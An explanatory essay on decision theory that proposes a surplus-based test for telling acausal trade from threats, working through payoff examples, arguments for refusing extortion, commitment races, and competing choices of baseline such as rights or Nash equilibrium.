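# Surplus creation versus value destruction as a test separating acausal trade from threats

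## What is acausal trade, and what does the surplus test say?

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other, in which each acts for the other's benefit because it expects the other to do likewise. The agents might live in separate universes, or so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Agents that can trade this way can also make threats. An agent can adopt a policy of doing something a stranger hates unless the stranger works out the policy from afar and does as the agent wishes. Some decision theorists hold that agents should accept the trades and refuse the threats, on the ground that complying with threats gives others a reason to make them.

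To follow that advice, an agent needs a way to tell trades from threats. One proposal uses the no-interaction outcome as its baseline, which is what each party gets if neither takes the other into account. A trade leaves both parties better off than this baseline, and the surplus is how much better off they are. A threat works through the prospect of leaving its target worse off than the baseline.

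### Trade without contact

Agents in separate universes can't inspect the goods, agree on a price or complain afterwards, as a shopper and a shopkeeper can. *"Fully" acausal trade* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019) gives the simple case of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself, "either in the next room or the next universe". Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A copy in the next room will at least meet the player afterwards, but nothing passes between players in different universes before or after the choice, so any reason to cooperate has to come from how the two players think.

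Prediction can supply such a reason. Suppose each agent can model the other well enough to work out how it would act. Each can then adopt a policy of producing what the other values if the other would do the same, and otherwise looking after itself. An agent that plans to cheat must expect its partner to have foreseen it. If the agents predict each other by simulation, they risk an infinite regress, because each simulated agent is itself simulating the simulator. In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch (2023) recommends arguments or formal proofs instead. Each agent writes a self-validating argument about the other, which avoids the regress and takes much less computation.

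Similarity between the agents could also make acausal trade possible. Suppose two programs with identical source code face a prisoner's dilemma. Neither can influence the other, but both will make the same decision, so one program's decision to cooperate is strong evidence that the other cooperates. Causal decision theory, as most of its defenders understand it, rates an act only by what it causes and gives this evidence no weight. Evidential decision theory rates an act by the outcomes one should expect given that one performs it, so it recommends cooperation. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) extends this reasoning from programs to people. As Treutlein (2023) sets out the argument in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the universe is probably large enough to contain many agents who reason much as humans do but pursue different goals. Humans who take those goals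 into account gain evidence that the distant agents do the same for human goals.

Treutlein regards ECL as the special case of acausal trade in which similar reasoning replaces mutual simulation, and finds no principled boundary between the two. Someone trying to predict a similar but not identical reasoner, who is trying to predict them in turn, faces much the same problem as a trader predicting a partner. But according to the FAQ *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a classic acausal trader usually wants to verify that its partner is cooperating, while a participant in ECL does not. Treutlein thinks that humans might be able to engage in ECL, but that trade by mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

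DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL should guide the choices of humans or early AI systems, because agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with others. One participant in the exchange under Tom Davidson's post *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* argues more broadly that nobody can be very sure acausal trade exists while decision theory lacks a formal solution that merits confidence.

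### Two makers in separate universes

Two makers live in separate universes. Each cares only about the total quantity of one good, wherever it exists, and the two care about different goods. With the same effort, each can make either 1 unit of the good it values or 10 units of the good the other values. If they ignore each other, each makes the good it values, and the total is 1 unit of each good. If each makes the good the other values, the total is 10 units of each good, a surplus of 9 for each maker.

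This example adapts one from *Acausal trade barriers* (Armstrong, 2015) and keeps its figures. Armstrong's makers are Clippy, who values paperclips, and Stapley, who values staples. Each can create either one of the item it values or ten of the other. Armstrong assumes that the two are identical except for their locations and goals, so they must either both cooperate or both defect, and they therefore cooperate.

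Without that assumption, the makers face a prisoner's dilemma. A maker that works for the other and gets nothing back ends with 0, while the other ends with 11. Whatever the other does, a maker gains 1 unit by making its own good. The no-interaction outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no party can do better by changing its own action alone. The link between the makers' decisions could lead them to cooperate instead. A maker that cooperates gives up the 1 unit it could have made for itself, and the other's cooperation is worth 10 units to it. Under evidential decision theory, a maker should therefore cooperate whenever its choice to do so raises the probability of the other's cooperation by more than one tenth.

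Diminishing returns can also create gains of this kind, even if neither player has a tenfold advantage at producing what the other values. In Treutlein's example, one player has 10 units of a resource and the other has 5. The first player's goal gains one unit of value for each unit either player spends on it. For the second player's goal, spending *x* units in one universe yields √(2*x*), so the first few units spent in each universe do the most good. If each player spends everything on its own goal, they get 10 and about 3.16. If the first player instead spends 1 unit on the second's goal, and the second spends 2 units on the first's, they get 11 and about 3.86.

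### A threat that costs nothing if it works

For a plain case of extortion, take the one in Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and each values money in proportion to its amount. By pressing a button, Alice can wipe out everything Bob owns, though doing so costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from Bob and says that she will press the button if he does not pay. In the order Alice, Bob, the outcomes are these:

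- No interaction gives (10,000, 10,000).
- Payment gives (11,000, 9,000).
- An executed threat gives (9,500, 0).

Alice can reach Bob's money, so this is an ordinary threat, not an acausal one. An acausal threat has the same structure, except that the target infers the threatener's policy instead of hearing a demand, and the harm is the creation of something the target disvalues in a place the target cannot reach.

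If Bob pays, no value is destroyed, since he and Alice have $20,000 between them both before the threat and after the payment. Value is destroyed only if Bob refuses and Alice presses the button, which wipes out $10,500 and leaves $9,500 in total. The value destruction that marks a threat therefore doesn't occur when the threat succeeds. To detect it, one has to ask what the proposer's policy would have led to if the target had refused.

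Asking whether both parties prefer the deal to a refusal does not separate trade from threats either, because here both do. Payment leaves Alice $1,500 better off and Bob $9,000 better off than if the threat were carried out. Baumann points out that, on this level, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since the two parties are in effect negotiating a price for not pressing the button.

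Bargaining theory measures such gains from the disagreement point, the set of payoffs that stands for what happens without agreement. In the formal model that Treutlein uses, a bargaining problem consists of the players, their possible actions, their payoffs and a disagreement point. Treutlein assumes that some feasible outcome leaves every player above that point, since otherwise it would make no sense for them to take part. If the disagreement point is (10,000, 10,000), Alice and Bob have nothing to bargain about, because any dollar one gains the other loses. Moving it to (9,500, 0) gives them $10,500 to divide. Treutlein considers both the Nash equilibrium and a "threat point", made up of actions that the players choose to improve their bargaining position, as disagreement points. The surplus test in effect requires measuring gains from the outcome without interaction and never from one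 that a threat has created.

### The two comparisons

Call the agent whose conditional policy makes the demand the proposer, and the agent of whom it demands something the target. Each party has three payoffs to consider. Write N for what it gets in the no-interaction outcome, D for what it gets in the deal outcome, where the target does what the proposer asks, and R for what it gets in the refusal outcome, where the target refuses and the proposer does what its policy prescribes. The test then consists of two comparisons:

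1. Does the deal leave both parties better off than no interaction? That is, do D(proposer) > N(proposer) and D(target) > N(target) both hold?
2. Does refusal leave the target worse off than no interaction? That is, does R(target) < N(target) hold?

A proposal is a trade if the deal passes the first comparison and refusing leaves the target no worse off than under N. It contains a threat whenever R(target) is below N(target). It is extortion if it contains a threat and the deal also leaves the target below N(target). In Baumann's case, the target, Bob, gets 0 if he refuses, 9,000 if he accepts the deal, and 10,000 if he and Alice never interact. As is typical of extortion, Bob prefers the deal to suffering the threat, but would rather never have dealt with Alice.

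With small additions, the makers' example can cover two more cases. In the first, a lopsided deal, the makers can divide their effort. The proposer demands that the target work for it full time, and in return spends one fifth of its own effort on the target's good. The proposer gets 10 units from the target and 0.8 from itself, and the target gets 2. If the target refuses, the proposer goes back to making its own good. In the second, a deal backed by a threat, the proposer can also make something that the target disvalues, and a full effort at this lowers the target's total by 10. The proposer offers the equal exchange, but its policy is to do this harm if the target refuses. After a refusal, the proposer would have none of its own good, and the target would have the 1 unit it makes for itself minus 10.

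| Case | No interaction | Deal | Refusal | Deal compared with no interaction | Refusal compared with no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trade | (1, 1) | (10, 10) | (1, 1) | Both better off | Target no worse off |
| Plain extortion | (10,000, 10,000) | (11,000, 9,000) | (9,500, 0) | Target worse off | Target worse off |
| Lopsided deal, no harm on refusal | (1, 1) | (10.8, 2) | (1, 1) | Both better off | Target no worse off |
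| Deal good for both, with a threat behind it | (1, 1) | (10, 10) | (0, −9) | Both better off | Target worse off |

*Payoffs in the order proposer, target. The figures for plain extortion are in dollars, the others in units of the good each maker values.*

The table omits the case where a deal would leave the target worse off than no interaction, but refusing would do it no harm. This case poses no problem because the target refuses. For example, without her button, Alice would only be asking for a gift of $1,000.

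The lopsided deal and the threat-backed deal are the hard cases. The lopsided deal gets the same result as plain trade on both comparisons, although the proposer takes 9.8 of the surplus and leaves the target 1. It is also wasteful, because the proposer gains only 0.8 more than in the equal exchange while the target gets 8 less. Anyone who thinks the target should turn it down needs a reason beyond the two comparisons. For the threat-backed deal, the comparisons give opposite results. A target that agrees ends up with 10, as in plain trade, but it may have agreed for fear of getting −9.

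### How others have put it

Versions of the test date back to at least 2010 and usually call the no-interaction outcome the "default". Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010) describes blackmail as a situation in which another agent's decision leaves the target with two options, "both of which are harmful to you (worse than the default)", one of them better for the blackmailer. In ordinary bargaining, on Nesov's account, the default is worse for the target than the options on offer. Taken strictly, this condition is too demanding, since a shopper who refuses a price ends up at the default, not above it. The surplus test requires only that refusal not leave the target below the default. Nesov also doubted that the distinction could depend so heavily on the default, and suspected that "blackmail" might describe an intuitive judgement about when to refuse rather than a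 simple property of the situation.

The fullest statement comes from Armstrong (2016), in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, who lays the matter out as a sequence of moves. The extorter either lets the default happen or makes a threat. The victim then resists or surrenders, and if the victim resists, the extorter carries out the threat or does not. Armstrong sets four conditions for extortion, and Baumann's figures meet them all:

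- Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter. Alice gets $11,000.
- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default. Bob gets $9,000 instead of $10,000.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than either holding back or the default. Alice would be left with $9,500.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default. Bob would be left with nothing.

Armstrong uses "threat" more broadly than the definitions above do. Armstrong describes trade negotiations as a series of threats from both sides, in which each side makes offers and implies that it will otherwise walk away. Such a "mere threat" is not extortion. Walking away returns the other party to the default, so it isn't a threat under the narrower definitions.

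Neither of the two comparisons states Armstrong's third condition, that carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off. Baumann says only that following through usually lowers the threatener's own utility, or at least does not raise it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threatener that announces a harmful action it would "otherwise not be interested in". In its example, a business rival says she will spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a competitor leaves the local market. If he stays, she may end up wasting the money only to make things worse for him. The surplus test accounts for this condition through its baseline, the outcome without any interaction. If the rival would have run the advertisements anyway because they win her customers, they are already part of that baseline,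 and her competitor loses nothing further by refusing.

These definitions all classify plain trade and plain extortion the same way, but they differ on the equal exchange with a threat behind it. Armstrong's conditions for extortion and Nesov's description of blackmail both exclude it, because the target that surrenders is better off than at the default. Baumann defines positive-sum trade as a change in the agents' actions that "increases the utility of both relative to the default option", and extortion as a threat to push the other agent below the default unless the threatener gets resources. The exchange meets both of Baumann's definitions.

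Baumann also has a third category, retaliation, in which one player takes an action that harms both, but only if the other has done something uncooperative or harmful. Suppose Bob has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he will press it if she presses hers. If she does, she is left with $7,500 instead of $9,500. On the second comparison, Bob's policy contains a threat, since carrying it out would leave Alice worse off than no interaction. But Bob demands only that she not press her button, and if she complies, both keep their $10,000. The deal outcome is then the same as no interaction, with no surplus or loss for anyone, so Bob's policy is neither trade nor extortion.

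## Why would an agent accept trades but refuse threats?

Once Alice has made a credible threat to press her button, Bob ends up with $9,000 if he pays and nothing if he refuses, so paying is the better choice considered alone. The case for refusing depends on why Alice would make the threat in the first place.

### Choosing a policy that others predict

Alice gains $1,000 if Bob pays, and loses $500 if he refuses and she presses the button. Suppose she always follows through. She then expects to gain from threatening Bob only if she thinks the chance that he will pay is above one third. If she can predict him well, she will threaten him only if he is the kind of person who pays. Bob therefore ends with $9,000 if he is predictably willing to pay, but keeps $10,000 if he predictably refuses, because Alice never threatens him.

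The same reasoning favours accepting trades. If others expect a maker to return cooperation, they cooperate with it and it ends with 10 units, but if they expect it never to do so, it ends with only the 1 unit it makes for itself. Here too, following the best policy looks like a mistake in isolation, because the maker would get 1 unit more by cheating a cooperative partner who had not foreseen it.

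People often use reputation to predict how someone will respond to a threat. Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that giving in encourages others to extort the same target, so the target can lose much more by paying than the sum demanded. Successful bargaining gives nobody a reason to harm the target, and makes further trade more likely. In separate universes no third party sees Bob pay, but an agent that can model him doesn't need a record of his past behaviour to predict his response.

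The target's decision theory matters more in that setting. According to Baumann, a causal decision theorist gives in to a sufficiently credible threat because refusing now cannot undo the threat. An agent that also counts non-causal links between decisions should refuse if refusing makes it sufficiently less likely that anyone threatens it in the first place.

### A test based on the target's reputation

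The incentive argument suggests a way to tell extortion from trade without sorting cases by intuition, which Nesov complained about in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*. A commenter on Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* proposed that an offer is extortion if the target does better when others know it will not respond, and trade if the target does better when others know it will. The commenter called this the most promising route to a formal distinction, but thought decision theory was too poorly understood to state it cleanly.

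The reputation test agrees with the surplus test in the simple cases. Bob ends with $10,000 if Alice knows he will refuse and $9,000 if she knows he will pay, so her demand is extortion. The maker ends with 1 unit if it is known to refuse and 10 if it is known to cooperate, so the equal exchange is a trade. In both cases, the proposer leaves a target alone if it is known to refuse, so that target gets its no-interaction payoff, N. A target known to accept gets the deal payoff, D. Both tests therefore compare N with D.

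The surplus test requires knowing the payoffs of a single encounter, including what would have happened without any interaction. The reputation test depends instead on how proposers treat an agent they expect to refuse, and whether they leave it alone, come back with a better offer or attack it anyway.

The surplus test and the reputation test can disagree if proposers do anything other than leave a known refuser alone. Suppose a proposer who expects the target to refuse the lopsided deal would offer the equal exchange instead. The target then gains from being known to refuse lopsided deals, so the reputation test counts the lopsided deal as extortion, even though it passes the surplus test. Now suppose Alice would press her button even against known refusers. Bob then does better if he is known to pay, so the reputation test no longer counts her demand as extortion, although the surplus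 test still does.

### Doing at least as well as a rock

The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an agent benefits from building in the ability to respond to positive-sum trade offers, but not the ability to respond to threats. A rock ignores threats, and behaving like one is simple and takes few resources, so he thinks a rational agent that does worse than a rock should just behave like one. He allows an exception for opponents who want to punish particular ways of making decisions and will accept a loss to do it.

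Yudkowsky's example adds a third option, Nuke, to the prisoner's dilemma, and both players get −100 if either chooses it. The players are programs that can read each other's source code, or political actors with a record of doing what they say. An extorter can adopt a policy to defect if the other player cooperates and choose Nuke otherwise. *Blackmail, nukes and the prisoner's dilemma*, an older treatment of the game, calls this policy "nuclear blackmail" and credits the method of modelling it to Yudkowsky.

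*Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, a question posted online in May 2025, quotes and challenges Yudkowsky's argument. One answer illustrates the argument with payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 10, and mutual defection gives each 5. If only one defects, the defector gets 15 and the cooperator gets 2.

Suppose a rock always defects. Nobody gains by nuking it, because defecting against it yields 5 and nuking it yields −100. The rock therefore gets 5. An agent that gives in to nuclear blackmail gets 2. An agent that cooperates with cooperators and ignores threats gets 10 from a partner of the same kind and 5 from a player that defects. In this example, responding to trade gets an agent 5 more than the rock, while responding to threats gets it 3 less.

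The 2025 post raises the challenge that a threatener might have a good reason to nuke rocks. Doing so would show other victims that turning themselves into rocks offers no protection, so they would go on surrendering, and that would be worth losing an occasional rock. This changes the game into Hawk–Dove, also called Chicken, in which each player wants to stand firm while the other yields, and the worst outcome comes if both stand firm. The threatener has become a rock that always stands firm, and the question is whether the sensible response is to yield.

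Such a threatener is less plausible the more it loses by carrying out its threats. With the payoffs above, a player who tries nuclear blackmail on everyone gets 15 from each player who gives in and −100 from each who does not. About 96% of the players it meets must give in for this to beat the 10 available from mutual cooperation. Alice would lose far less by carrying out her threat. If she could not tell payers from refusers, threatening everyone would be profitable as soon as more than a third of them paid.

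A threatener does better if it can tell which agents will give in. Another answer to the 2025 post describes a "Prudent Extorter", which extorts agents that give in, cooperates with those that resist extortion and return cooperation, and defects against everyone else. Prudent Extorters can cooperate with one another and waste nothing on rocks. Yudkowsky's advice works against them because they threaten only agents that respond to threats.

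### When some threateners carry on regardless

Suppose a fraction *f* of the threateners Bob might meet are imprudent, meaning they will threaten him and follow through whatever his policy is. The others predict him perfectly and threaten him only if he would give in. Bob cannot tell the two kinds apart.

If Bob's policy is to pay, both kinds threaten him and he always ends with $9,000. If his policy is to refuse, he loses everything to the first kind and keeps $10,000 with the second, for an average of 10,000(1 − *f*). Refusing is better only if this average exceeds $9,000, which requires *f* to be below 0.1. If one threatener in five is of the first kind, a refuser averages $8,000, while a payer still has $9,000.

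In terms of the target's payoffs from no interaction (N), the deal (D) and refusal (R), the condition is

*f* < (N − D) / (N − R).

The numerator is what the target loses by giving in, and the denominator is what it loses if the threatener carries out the threat. The case for refusal is therefore weakest when the threat is severe and the demand is small. If Alice asked for $100 instead of $1,000, Bob would do better to refuse only if fewer than 1% of threateners carried on regardless.

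The answer that supplied the payoffs for the nuclear game in *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* reaches a threshold of the same form. It describes two kinds of extorters. Some can predict the target and adopted their policy in the hope of gain, while "natural" extorters got theirs from some odd process of evolution or learning. Giving in yields 2. Refusing yields −100 against a natural extorter and 10 against everyone else, so refusing is better if natural extorters make up less than 4/55 of the population, or about 7.27%. The answer's author considers that a very high frequency and does not expect natural extorters to be so common.

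A follow-up in the same discussion raises a harder case, in which the extorter has never considered this particular target's way of making decisions. It expects most of the agents it meets to give in, and accepts the occasional disaster with one that doesn't. To the target, such an extorter is like a natural disaster, because the target's policy did nothing to bring it about. The reply was that a target should estimate how much its decision procedure influences the other player's, and act on the expected value.

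This makes *f* depend partly on how other targets behave. If most agents give in, a careless threatener can gain by threatening everyone, and a lone refuser suffers for refusing. The same threatener loses if most agents refuse. Baumann therefore treats the prevalence of "never give in" attitudes as one factor in whether extortion is feasible. Baumann also describes measures against extortion as a public good, which most agents have reason to want but each has reason to leave to others.

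### Refusing after the threat has arrived

An agent that refuses threats may still face one, because predictors make mistakes. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to refusing in that situation. He is criticising functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. Under this theory, an agent considers what would follow if the theory itself recommended a given act, and so takes into account how others would have predicted that act.

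Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting what victims will do. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing has no value as a signal. Functional decision theory recommends refusing because people who refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz finds this insane, since the blackmail has already happened and can no longer be avoided, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

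The example also combines a tiny demand with a terrible threat, and the condition on *f* is hardest to meet in such cases. If the victim valued escaping ruin at just $10,000, refusal would be the better policy only if fewer than one in 10,000 threateners carried on regardless. One can therefore accept the incentive argument and still doubt that it supports refusal in such a case.

Schwarz also questions the claim that refusers fare better. Among people who face the blackmailer, those who pay do far better. Refusers do better only if one also counts the blackmail they never encounter, and even this depends on the environment. Someone might, for instance, punish agents who follow functional decision theory. Yudkowsky's exception covers that case, but it limits the argument to environments where such punishers are rare.

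Schwarz suggests that agents could also be made to resist blackmail by changing what they care about. A victim with enough pride would rather suffer exposure and bring the blackmailer down too than submit. Refusing is then the best choice even after the threat has arrived, so causal decision theory recommends it. Blackmailers who know this have as much reason to avoid such a victim as they would a follower of functional decision theory.

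### Why should the threatener be the one to adapt?

The incentive argument depends on Bob settling on refusal and Alice then adjusting to him. But Alice could instead settle on threatening and following through, and leave Bob to adjust to her. Each combination of their policies gives the following payoffs in dollars, with Alice's listed first.

| | Bob would pay | Bob would refuse |
|---|---|---|
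| Alice threatens and follows through | (11,000, 9,000) | (9,500, 0) |
| Alice makes no threat | (10,000, 10,000) | (10,000, 10,000) |

There are two Nash equilibria. In one, Alice threatens and Bob pays. In the other, Bob would refuse and Alice makes no threat. If neither policy influences the other, Bob never gains from a policy of refusing. He has $10,000 under either policy if Alice makes no threat, and refusing leaves him with $9,000 less than paying if she makes one. A policy of refusing helps Bob only if it influences what Alice does.

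DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, disputes the assumption that this influence runs only one way. The objection is to a proposal that agents should commit to fair demands and reject unfair ones, but it applies equally to refusing threats. An agent with such a policy doesn't adapt its behaviour to the other side's, to avoid being exploited. It then can't be confident that the other side will adapt to the agent's behaviour. A threatener might expect many agents to comply if its demand does not depend on their response, and so make the demand unconditional.

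DiGiovanni doubts one possible answer, that sufficiently capable agents will all reason the same way and so settle on the same policy. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a situation differently, notice different evidence or start from different beliefs about who they are likely to meet. Agents may also face high-stakes bargaining before they become very capable.

Updatelessness also doesn't settle whether an agent should refuse threats. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before learning things that weaken its bargaining position, such as the fact that someone has already threatened it. This protects it from an opponent whose only advantage is moving first. But if both sides ignore each other's demands, they are playing a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves, and the more each expects the other to yield, the more reason it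 has to stand firm.

Better prediction does not clearly favour the threatener or the target. Baumann considers agents who can read and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, but it seems at first just as plausible that the threatener commits to carrying out the threat and the target, foreseeing that, gives in. If only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor may even have the advantage, since it can make a commitment that the better predictor will see and have to take into account.

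In the acausal case, the target has an additional defence, because a distant threat can influence only a target that works out the threatener's policy. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that each side should therefore make its commitments before simulating the other. By the time either side discovered a threat, it would already have committed not to back down, so threatening it would gain nothing.

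Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. A target could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any threatener that had locked itself in before it could know about the exception. This would help the target against such threateners without creating more of them, because the exception excludes any threatener whose choice it influenced. But if targets reason this way, locking oneself in without first looking at the target's commitment is a winning strategy after all.

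A reply under the post defends refusal even against a threatener that has turned itself into a rock. Its writer argues that the target's real opponent is the earlier agent that decided to become a rock, and that refusing reduces what that agent gains from the decision. If many rocks are former agents that hid their origins, other players will learn to suspect every rock, and the disguise will stop working. The post's author noted that this defense requires the target's refusal to influence agents that may be too simple to simulate the target. The author thought this might be possible, because a complex mind's decisions may rest on simpler procedures that a simpler mind can imagine.

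Baumann suggests another reason not to make threats, which is that an updateless agent might reason as if it did not yet know whether it would be the threatener or the target. In the button case, the average payoff across the two roles is $10,000 if nobody makes threats or if every threat succeeds, but only $4,750 when a target refuses and the threatener follows through. Such an agent gains nothing from a general practice of extortion and loses heavily whenever it fails. However, Baumann notes that this conclusion depends on a strong correlation between the agent's decision and those of others. A threatener that expects no such correlation does not have this reason to hold back.

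DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be the exception, because fewer agents will accept them than will accept fair ones, and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. But possible minds vary widely, and some may find the chance to exploit others worth the risk.

In a research agenda on conflict between powerful AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore looks for ways to reduce the damage if both sides commit to incompatible policies. In one approach, an agent gives its successor a "surrogate goal", a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. This is meant to draw threats towards the new goal without changing what the successor would concede. If bargaining then fails, the threatener attacks something the original agent never valued.

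## What counts as the outcome without any interaction?

The surplus test compares every proposal with N, the no-interaction outcome. Bob can no longer get N when he has to decide, because Alice has already made her demand and he can only pay or lose everything.

### Why should an outcome that did not happen matter?

In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, Nesov asked why the default should be special if the target already knows it will not happen. That leaves only the deal and the refusal, and Nesov saw no way to tell blackmail from trade by their payoffs. An agent that cannot tell them apart would have to count a stranger's restraint as a "charitable gift of not blowing up your car".

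The wording of a proposal doesn't distinguish threats from offers either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion notes that conditional threats and ordinary offers to do something for payment both have the form "P will bring about C if and only if Q does A". A robber threatening to kill someone could say "your money or your life", and so could a pharmaceutical company selling a drug that would save that person's life.

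One reply to Nesov was that the default is whatever requires no effort from the other party. Blowing up a car and giving someone food both take effort, so by default neither happens. But someone who enjoys blowing up cars would gladly make the effort, and a demand for $10,000 from such a person still looks like blackmail. Nesov also objected that a world in which the blackmailer stays away is just as counterfactual as one in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster gives the victim $1,000, so we need a reason to compare the victim's options with the first world rather than the second.

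The best answer in that discussion was that a convincing commitment to refuse would have kept the blackmailer away, whereas no commitment could have produced the monster. As in the earlier incentive argument, the default matters because the target's policy helps determine whether it happens. Nesov still wanted to know which feature of a situation lets an agent recognise this influence.

### Two noisy neighbours

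The default can determine whether an offer is a trade or extortion. In an example from another online discussion, a neighbour plays loud music and offers to turn it down for $10. This is a trade if he likes his music loud, but extortion if he plays it so that people will give him money to stop.

Suppose the noise is as bad for the listener as losing $30. The first neighbour gets $6 worth of enjoyment from it. The second dislikes it too, and playing it costs him the equivalent of $2. Armstrong's model of extortion then gives these payoffs:

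| Point in Armstrong's model | Neighbour who likes loud music | Neighbour who plays it for money |
|---|---|---|
| Default: nobody makes a demand | (6, −30) | (0, 0) |
| Demand, and the listener surrenders | (10, −10) | (10, −10) |
| Demand, the listener resists, and the music stays loud | (6, −30) | (−2, −30) |
| Demand, the listener resists, and the neighbour turns it down anyway | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

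*Payoffs in dollars, in the order neighbour, listener. A quiet evening without any payment counts as zero.*

The second neighbour meets all of Armstrong's conditions. He does best if the listener surrenders, which leaves the listener $10 below the default. Keeping the music on would leave both of them below the default, and he would rather back down than do it. The first neighbour also does best if the listener surrenders, but he meets none of the other conditions. Surrender leaves the listener $20 above the default, and if the listener resists, both of them end up at the default.

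The listener's own payoffs differ only in the first row, so Nesov was right that the target can't tell from its remaining options which kind of proposal it faces. The neighbour's payoffs do give a clue. After a refusal, the first neighbour would rather keep the music on (6 against 0), and the second would rather turn it off (0 against −2). A listener who knows this can work out what each would have done with no prospect of money. It is only a clue, because the neighbour has an incentive to say that he loves his music, and because the person who enjoys blowing up cars would pass the same check.

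Some philosophers would treat the two neighbours alike. Michael Gorr, for example, sets the baseline by what the recipient of a proposal would prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepts that offering to give up a habit for a fee is coercive if the other person severely dislikes the habit. His example is a man who offers to change his television watching because an acquaintance disapproves of it. The encyclopedia's main objection is that people can prefer almost anything. Customers would prefer free electricity, so a company that cuts them off for not paying their bills might also count as coercing them.

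### When the parties disagree about the default

Armstrong's diagram takes the default as given, but in real disputes the parties often disagree about it. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans saw a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default and thought the Soviet Union was recklessly violating it. The Soviets thought any country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Once the American blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war. Armstrong notes that practically nothing could count as extortion compared with that.

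The crisis ended in a deal that *On the Legitimating Effects of Brinksmanship* (Duck of Minerva, 2022) recounts: the Soviets would halt their deployment, and the United States would agree not to invade Cuba and would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey and Italy. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, promised the removal on condition that it stay secret. Measured against the American default, the United States gave up its Jupiters to recover something it already had, much as a victim of extortion does. Measured against the Soviet default, the United States used a blockade to force out missiles that the Soviets had every right to keep in Cuba, although it gave something in return. Measured against a default of nuclear war, the deal was a trade with an enormous surplus.

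In Armstrong's second case, management wants to cut wages, and the union replies that decent pay is long-standing company policy. Management answers that the default is a profitable company, and that pay should fall because the industry is in decline. After some negotiation, the two sides reach the outline of an understanding. Armstrong asks whether this outline is now the default for the rest of the talks.

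Negotiators can exploit this uncertainty. One might say that he is happy with the terms but isn't sure he can control his army once it arrives. Another might say that his president is crazy, but promise to try to persuade him. Neither admits to making a threat. Both describe the harm as what will happen by default, and say they are trying to prevent it.

The third case involves no bad faith. Two people are negotiating to trade water for food, and both will die without a deal. If death is the default, then any deal that keeps both alive is a trade, even if one of them gives up nearly everything. But neither would ever want to end up with no deal, so Armstrong wonders whether something that will never realistically happen can be a default. The alternative is a default in which they trade at least enough for both to survive. Refusing to deal would then be a threat, because it would leave the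 other person far below the default.

None of this settles what is fair. Armstrong points out that people can extort fair treatment, and that many boycotts by the American civil rights movement would count as extortion under some choices of default.

### Four candidate baselines

Four ways of fixing the default recur in these discussions:

- Absence. The proposer does not exist, or has no contact with the target.
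- An unresponsive target. The proposer does what it would do if it thought the target could not respond to incentives.
- Nash equilibrium. Each party does the best it can for itself, given what the others do.
- Norms or rights. The proposer does what it ought to do, or at least respects the target's rights.

The table applies each of them to the cases so far. "Threat" means that refusal would leave the target worse off than the baseline.

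| Proposal | Absence | Unresponsive target | Nash equilibrium | Norms or rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour who likes loud music asks for $10 | Threat | No threat | No threat | Threat if the listener has a right to quiet |
| Neighbour who plays it for money asks for $10 | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat if the listener has a right to quiet |
| The Soviets will leave missiles in Cuba unless the US makes concessions | Threat | Depends on why they sent them | No single answer | Disputed |
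| Workers must accept a pay cut or leave | No threat | No threat | No threat | Threat if they have a right to the old pay |
| Owner of the water names a price and will otherwise walk away | No threat | No threat | No threat | Threat if each owes the other survival |

The most literal reading of "no interaction" is that the other party is absent, but under this baseline the first neighbour is classified wrongly. If his house were empty, the listener's evenings would be quiet, so his offer counts as a threat. Anyone whose ordinary life bothers other people would likewise count as an extorter for offering to change it for money. Refusing to pay such a neighbour does not discourage the noise, because he never made it for the money.

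The second baseline comes from a commenter on Nesov's post and separates the two neighbours correctly. It can also give different verdicts on identical demands. Suppose a passer-by will rescue a drowning child only for $1,000. If he would have helped a parent who could not be made to pay, his demand is blackmail. The same demand from Clippy, who cares only about paperclips and would otherwise let the child drown, is a trade. These verdicts fit the incentive argument, because a parent known to refuse such demands would get free help from the passer-by but no help from Clippy. It may still seem perverse to judge the decent passer-by more harshly.

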